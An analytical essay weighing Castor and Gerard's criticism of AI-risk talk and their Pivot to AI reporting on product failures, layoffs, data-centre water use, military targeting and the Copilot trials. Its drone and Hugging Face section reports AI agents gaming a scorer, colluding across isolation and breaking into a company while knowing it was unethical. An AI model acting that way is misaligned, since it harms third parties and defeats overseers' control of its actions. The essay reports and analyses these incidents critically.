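Castor and Gerard's second explanation for talk of catastrophe was that it is profitable. When Altman called for licensing before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, they took it as a request for "a regulatory moat around his business", meaning rules that keep competitors out. They also asked why, if his product might destroy humanity, nobody took him at his word and shut OpenAI down.

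The suspicion was reasonable, because licensing tends to favor established companies, which can afford the lawyers, and Altman was resisting European rules at about the same time. But Altman also told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies, and Marcus, who had no chatbot business to protect, testified at the same hearing in favor of a new regulator. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That supports the view that his opinions on regulation follow OpenAI's interests, though a company that expected licensing to protect it from competitors would presumably have kept asking for it.

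Castor and Gerard also exaggerated the testimony. They wrote that Altman told the senators his autocomplete was a risk to the continued existence of the human race. The closest the hearing came to this was when Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line about superhuman machine intelligence that Altman had written in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Castor and Gerard themselves quoted a 2016 New Yorker profile in which he boasted of stockpiling guns, gold and gas masks in case of disasters that included an AI "that attacks us". His fear of AI may have been useful to him later, but he didn't make it up to sell ChatGPT.

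Their other target was the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a single sentence saying that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Castor and Gerard wrote that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that promoted the statement, got "about 90%" of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Its main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Castor and Gerard also wrote that Moskovitz's software company, Asana, was "largely funded by Sam Altman", and concluded that the statement came from "the same small group of tech funders".

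Open Philanthropy did fund the center, giving it $5.16 million in 2022, but the 90% figure is harder to support. In an October 2023 court filing, FTX's bankruptcy lawyers said the exchange had paid the center $6.5 million in 2022. On those two sums alone, Open Philanthropy's share for that year would be less than half. The 90% figure might be right for another period. The claim about Asana is exaggerated, because Altman led one $50 million funding round in 2016 and other investors led the rest.

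The funding also does little to explain why many of the people signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely about the dangers, so it's unlikely that he signed to protect an AI business. Castor and Gerard had a better point about the security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed and then explained that he had meant something milder, since people who disagree with one another can sign the same one-sentence statement.

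Castor and Gerard's argument is a good reason to discount what Altman says about AI risk, but even a perfect account of who gains would not establish whether the danger is real. That requires looking at the systems. If a man who sells fire alarms says that a house has bad wiring, the owner has good reason to get a second opinion, but the salesman's motive doesn't show that the wiring is safe.

### Yudkowsky, the rationalists and FTX

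The motive argument also fits badly with what Castor and Gerard wrote about Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer among the rationalists. They said his only achievements were a popular Harry Potter fan novel and raising money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which "does almost no research". But they also stressed that "he is completely sincere" and "means every word he says".

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced with air strikes, if necessary, on data centers that broke it. Castor and Gerard treated the air strikes as a sign of fanaticism. The proposal alarmed many other people too, but it would have shut down OpenAI's main business, so it can't be part of a plan to protect that business. Castor and Gerard granted that an AI takeover was "not impossible" but objected that the technology was not "within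 a million miles of that". So they disagreed with Yudkowsky partly about how far away the danger was, and the results since 2023 have weakened their side of that disagreement.

Castor and Gerard were wrong to say that the warnings "originate with" Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people use a machine they can't stop in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, added the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it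 was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Castor and Gerard traced the fear of AI catastrophe to *Frankenstein* (1818) and the play *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920), then skipped the scientists between those works and Yudkowsky. They could easily have defended the narrower claim that Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to turn that fear into a movement.

Their knowledge of crypto helped them cover FTX. Castor and Gerard described Sam Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm Alameda Research, as "true believers" in AI doom. Besides paying the Center for AI Safety, FTX had a charitable fund with AI risk among its main causes, and it invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Effective altruists had relied on a man who turned out to be stealing from his customers, which is a serious mark against their judgment of donors but has no bearing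 on Wiener's argument.

Gerard disliked the rationalists. *Reliable Sources* (2024), a long and hostile essay by TracingWoodgrains about Gerard's Wikipedia editing, described years of posts mocking them, some on a forum devoted to sneering at them. TracingWoodgrains also accused him of trying to link rationalists in the public mind with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, partly by using a passing sentence in a TechCrunch article. One reader doubted that the two groups were still so separate, citing their overlap at recent events. TracingWoodgrains admitted to being a close onlooker with strong opinions. Asked for comment, Gerard replied that he couldn't see it as "any sort of productive use of my time". His dislike of rationalists is a reason to check his claims about them, as Altman's business interests are a reason to check what Altman says.

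### The killer drone and the Hugging Face break-in

Castor and Gerard said that all the doom scenarios were "literally straight out of science fiction", and they had an example from the week of their essay. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, when the drone's human operator refused permission to strike, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. Vice reported that the simulation had actually been run.

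No such test had taken place. The Air Force denied it, Vice corrected its story three times, and the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, explained that Hamilton had been describing a thought experiment. Castor and Gerard, who were good at this kind of debunking, set all this out accurately on 3 June, two days after Vice's story.

They also thought the story made no sense, asking, "Why would you program your AI that way in the first place?" But one of their readers had seen a well-referenced list of AI systems that cheated to reach their goals, including some that learned to crash a computer game to avoid losing, and so didn't think the drone scenario was "completely deranged". Nobody programs such behavior on purpose, but a system trained to get a high score may find a way to get one that its designers didn't foresee.

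That happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

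Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They expected the automatic scorer to catch them and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized in their written reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task. They joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their "peers". The investigators had six days at OpenAI and access to over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it.

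The break-in shares the central idea of Hamilton's story, in which a system treats whatever stands between it and its score as an obstacle. But it differs in important ways, since nobody died and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain power. OpenAI had also turned off the model's guardrails for the test, as Willison (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI said the unreleased model involved was a research prototype never intended for the public, and that the company had since deactivated it. The incident fell far short of human extinction, but it is strong evidence against dismissing such scenarios just because they resemble fiction.

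Many people dismissed the attack anyway. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered them in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), again without naming Castor or Gerard. Some had told him that the attack was marketing, which is essentially what Castor and Gerard had said about Altman's warnings. Newton found this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and hadn't noticed for several days, and law enforcement had become involved. He conceded that the company might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit outweighed the damage.

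Others said that the models had merely absorbed science fiction in training. Newton replied that if stories about rogue machines help produce such machines, people should worry more. His reply also applies to Castor and Gerard, who treated a scenario's origin in fiction as a reason to ignore it.

One of the investigators went further in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calling the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The prediction that it might be the last is a guess, and whether it proves right depends on how fast AI improves and how much its developers learn from the attack.

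Gerard has kept his focus on money. In September 2026, two months after the attack, he said in an interview that AI is above all a financial and economic story and not really one about technology, according to 1/200. That view explains SoftBank's loans and OpenAI's fundraising well, but it can't account for 700 agents breaking into another company to find out how a test was scored.

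## Their reporting on harm and failure in AI products

Pivot to AI mostly covers products that went wrong. The reasoning behind that coverage dates from the June 2023 essay, in which Castor and Gerard wrote that venture capitalists' "actual use case for AI is treating workers badly". They thought the real threat came from people who used warnings of extinction as an excuse to ignore present problems and made money "by destroying labor conditions and making products worse".

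### The strike, the helpline and the lawyers

Their first example was the Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, which was then on strike. Writers suspected that studios would get a bad script from a chatbot and then pay a writer less to fix it than to write a new one. Their suspicion doesn't show what studios had planned, but it shaped the contract that ended the strike in September 2023, after 148 days. Under the contract, studios can't require writers to use AI, can't treat its output as source material, and must tell writers when material they are given came from AI.

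The second, worse example was the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, where staff had formed a union. Castor and Gerard wrote that executives replaced the staff with a chatbot, Tessa, four days later. The executives only announced the closure that day, and the helpline closed at the start of June. By then Tessa had given dieting advice to people with eating disorders and the charity had taken it offline, so callers lost both services. The charity denied that Tessa was meant as a replacement. Researchers had originally designed Tessa to choose among answers they had written, but the company running it later added generative AI.

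Castor and Gerard discussed the lawyers who filed invented precedents in a different part of the essay's argument, about trusting chatbots too much. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the citations after the court questioned them. He also wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. Their client, who was suing an airline over an injury, lost his case the same day because he had sued too late. Castor and Gerard also described a Texas A&M professor who asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays. It said that it might have, so he gave them zeros, which the university later reversed.

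### Deloitte's partial refund

By 2025 the site was covering a new failure almost every day. One involved the consulting firm Deloitte, which an Australian government department had hired to review a welfare system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. Deloitte's report came out in July 2025 and found widespread problems with the system, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. A researcher then noticed that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of its fee, which was about US$290,000 according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

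Gerard's headline was "Deloitte Australia retracts ChatGPT report, refunds government", according to MyPodcastData's episode list. The story is true, but the headline exaggerates it. Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version, according to a note in the new version that Willison (2025) quoted, and gave only a partial refund. People Matters reported that the firm had used GPT-4o, a model that also powered ChatGPT, through a Microsoft service that the department had licensed.

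Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. That may be so, but a client who finds an invented court quotation in a review has good reason to check the rest. Australian senator Deborah O'Neill said the firm had "a human intelligence problem", which is fair, since anyone at Deloitte could have looked up the references. In November, Fortune reported a similar case involving a million-dollar report for a government in Canada.

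### Block's layoffs

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it was cutting more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. He told shareholders that a much smaller team using Block's AI tools "can do more and do it better", Capital Brief reported. Block's quarterly gross profit was up 24% on the year before, according to Fortune (2026), so the company wasn't in obvious trouble.

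Gerard titled his episode "Block's AI layoffs are fake too". The layoffs were real, so he presumably meant that AI wasn't the reason for them. He had good reason to be suspicious. Block grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,428 by the end of 2022, as Malik (2026) pointed out in a post calling the cuts "pure theater". Even after the layoffs, it had about 50% more employees than in 2019. Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, and blamed the divided structure of its two main businesses, Square and Cash App, according to eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs*.

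Current and former employees also doubted the explanation, telling the Guardian that AI couldn't do their jobs. One, identified as Mark, had wondered in September 2025 whether he was training Block's tools to replace him, but he didn't think the technology was advanced enough yet, according to the article's opening in AInauten's *Current and former Block workers say AI can’t do their jobs*. Employees know their own work better than outsiders do, but they also have a motive to believe they can't be replaced. Another worker had joined Block to build AI and lost her job within weeks, according to a second Fortune (2026) article.

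Over-hiring doesn't fully explain the layoffs, however. Dorsey was aiming for more than $2 million in gross profit per employee, four times the pre-pandemic level according to eWeek. He could have undone a hiring mistake without going nearly that far. But the target isn't evidence that AI can do the work of the people he laid off. Gizmodo reported that when Wired asked whether he was using AI as a cover for ordinary cost-cutting, Dorsey called the layoffs "proactive", which suggests he was betting on what AI would soon be able to do. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026), one of Gerard's listed sources, described both readings. It would have been fair to use the word "unproven" instead of "fake", which was too strong.

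The 2023 claim about workers can hold even if AI does their jobs badly, because an employer only needs investors to believe that AI does them well.

### Google's water

Google plans to build three data centers in Botetourt County, Virginia, and would probably cool them by evaporating water. The local water authority released the contracts to The Roanoke Rambler, a local news site, but blacked out the expected water use as "proprietary information". The site's founder sued, paying $86 in filing fees, and argued the case himself. A senior director at Google said in an affidavit that competitors could infer the project's size and design from its water use. The founder replied that Google already publishes the water use of each of its data centers. His article *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret* reports that Judge Leisa Ciaffone ruled for him in November 2025, writing that giving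 the public the figures "when the ink is dry on the deal is useless".

The water authority released the figures on 23 February 2026, after an appeals court twice declined to step in. It had agreed to supply 2 million gallons a day, with a possible increase to 8 million, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*.

Gerard covered the case on 6 March under the title "How much water do the data centres use? It's a secret!", with the tagline "Google goes to court not to tell you". The tagline is fair even though the authority was the defendant, because Google's lawyers had joined the authority's second attempt to stop the release of the figures. The title was out of date, because the figures had been public for eleven days. Gerard's own source list included the local television report by WSLS (2026) about their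 release. Secrecy was still a reasonable complaint. The authority's director told WVTF (2026) that Google was the first company whose confidentiality agreement had continued after it announced its project.

The Western Virginia Water Authority's biggest customer, a Coca-Cola bottling plant, uses about 260,000 gallons of water a day. Google would start at 2 million, nearly eight times as much. The authority's *A Message for Our Customers* (2026) gives its current output as 21 million gallons a day and its previous high as 23 million. It could therefore supply Google's first 2 million without exceeding that high, but supplying 8 million would far exceed it. The authority promised to approve any increase only if it could still meet everyone else's demand. WSLS reported that the county attorney warned the area might need a new water source in the 2030s instead of the 2060s.

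The same numbers look much smaller on a national scale. Google used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, or about 30 million a day, and Willison (2026) calculated that 40 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley use as much. Water use is a serious problem in some places and a minor one in others, so residents have good reason to know the local figure before officials sign a contract. By June 2026, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had begun new efforts to explain their water use, according to Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026).

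### Chatbots in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later Gerard published "Get your war on: AI chatbots in the kill chain", with the tagline "what if Anthropic and OpenAI were both bad". The kill chain is the series of steps between finding a target and striking it. Anthropic had just fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its AI, and OpenAI had reached a deal of its own. Gerard's listed sources included a Wall Street Journal item headlined "U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban".

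That headline supports the claim that the military used Anthropic's AI during the strikes, but it doesn't show what for. Newsweek later provided part of the answer in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reporting that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, which supports Gerard's title.

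One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon hadn't released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nobody outside the military can yet say whether a chatbot contributed to the deaths. If even Anthropic doesn't know how the military used its model, Amodei's assurance that a human makes the final decision is hard to check.

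### The British government's Copilot trials

In September 2025 the site ran the headline "UK government productivity not enhanced by Copilot AI". Microsoft 365 Copilot is an LLM assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports that the department gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest at random.

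Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they didn't use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost. On average, Copilot saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document and 0.2 hours on an email, but scheduling took 0.6 hours longer. The evaluators could use only 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%, and volunteers wrote 82% of them.

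They also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
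| Analyzing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each group had two or three people, so one unusually slow reader could account for much of the gap in the first row. The Excel result is still awkward for Copilot's supporters, because participants had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved time on data analysis.

The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. They said this was "not a key aim" and that they had collected little data on it. Some staff spent the time on more important work, and others took a walk at lunch. The headline presented the lack of evidence for a gain as a finding of no gain, and applied one department's result to the whole government. The evaluators were partly to blame for the confusion because they listed productivity as one of their three themes but mostly measured time.

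The Department for Work and Pensions ran a larger trial with a comparison group from October 2024 to March 2025. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 staff who had no licence. After adjusting for differences such as grade, age, job and interest in AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

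These results are better evidence than the diaries, but they have serious weaknesses. Licences went to people who asked first or whose managers and colleagues put them forward. The researchers had no measurements from before the trial, and every outcome was self-reported. Without the adjustments for interest in AI and experience with it, the estimated saving was only 10 to 12 minutes. Staff reported their earlier interest in AI after months of using Copilot, which may have affected how they remembered it.

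The 19 minutes is also an average across eight kinds of task. The estimates for those tasks add up to more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour. At least some of the self-reported times must be very inaccurate.

The wider UK government experiment involved 20,000 employees and included both departments. Participants reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the Department for Work and Pensions noted that the experiment had no formal comparison group. The trials suggest that Copilot saved many office workers a little time, mostly on writing and summarizing, but they don't establish whether the departments got more done. Gerard listed the pensions department's evaluation among the sources for a February 2026 episode titled "Copilot: insecure and unhelpful, but oh those influencers!". He also listed a source about a bug that let Copilot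 summarize confidential emails, which supports "insecure". But the people who used Copilot in the pensions department's evaluation considered it helpful.

### What a daily list of failures leaves out

The Copilot evaluators could estimate an average because they recorded successes as well as failures, but a site that looks for one failure every weekday can't. Suppose people use a product a million times a day and it goes badly wrong once in every 100,000 uses, which gives ten possible stories a day. If its makers cut the failures by 90%, the site could still publish one every day, and its readers wouldn't notice the improvement. Gerard also asks his audience for story tips, and people who enjoy the site are more likely to send him failures than successes.

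A September 2025 episode listed by MyPodcastData cites a report that faulty AI grading affected hundreds of student essays in Massachusetts. A wrong grade harms the student who receives it, however rare such errors are. But comparing the software with human graders requires knowing how many essays it graded and how often people make the same mistakes.

Layoffs raise the same problem. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month across the United States, so the layoffs Block announced nearly matched the monthly average. The count depends on the reasons employers give, which Gerard disputed.

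Single cases are better at showing how a failure happens and who it harms. One invented court quotation is enough to prove that Deloitte's checks failed. The Virginia lawsuit showed how a company and a public body kept residents from learning about a shared water supply, and establishing that didn't require a survey of data centers. Companies also select their evidence, usually to highlight successes, and a reader who sees only those stories knows just as little about the average result.

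### Whether warnings of extinction distract

Castor and Gerard thought that focusing on future catastrophe drew attention away from cases like these. They wrote that the funders behind the Statement on AI Risk wanted people to worry about "sci-fi scenarios" instead of the damage their businesses were doing. They also argued that Altman resisted European rules because those rules dealt with what AI companies were actually doing wrong. Their argument has some merit, since legislators have limited time and a company may find it easier to support rules about a distant danger than to pay writers or disclose its water use.

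In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw concern away from present harms. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. Reading a headline is a weak test of distraction, and the experiments didn't measure how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money, where the two concerns are more likely to compete.

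Local election results also count against the distraction argument. In November 2026, after years of warnings about extinction, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

Some cases, such as the targeting in Iran, belong to both debates. People who worry about losing control of AI and people who worry about its present victims both have reason to ask who checked the targets and how much time they had.
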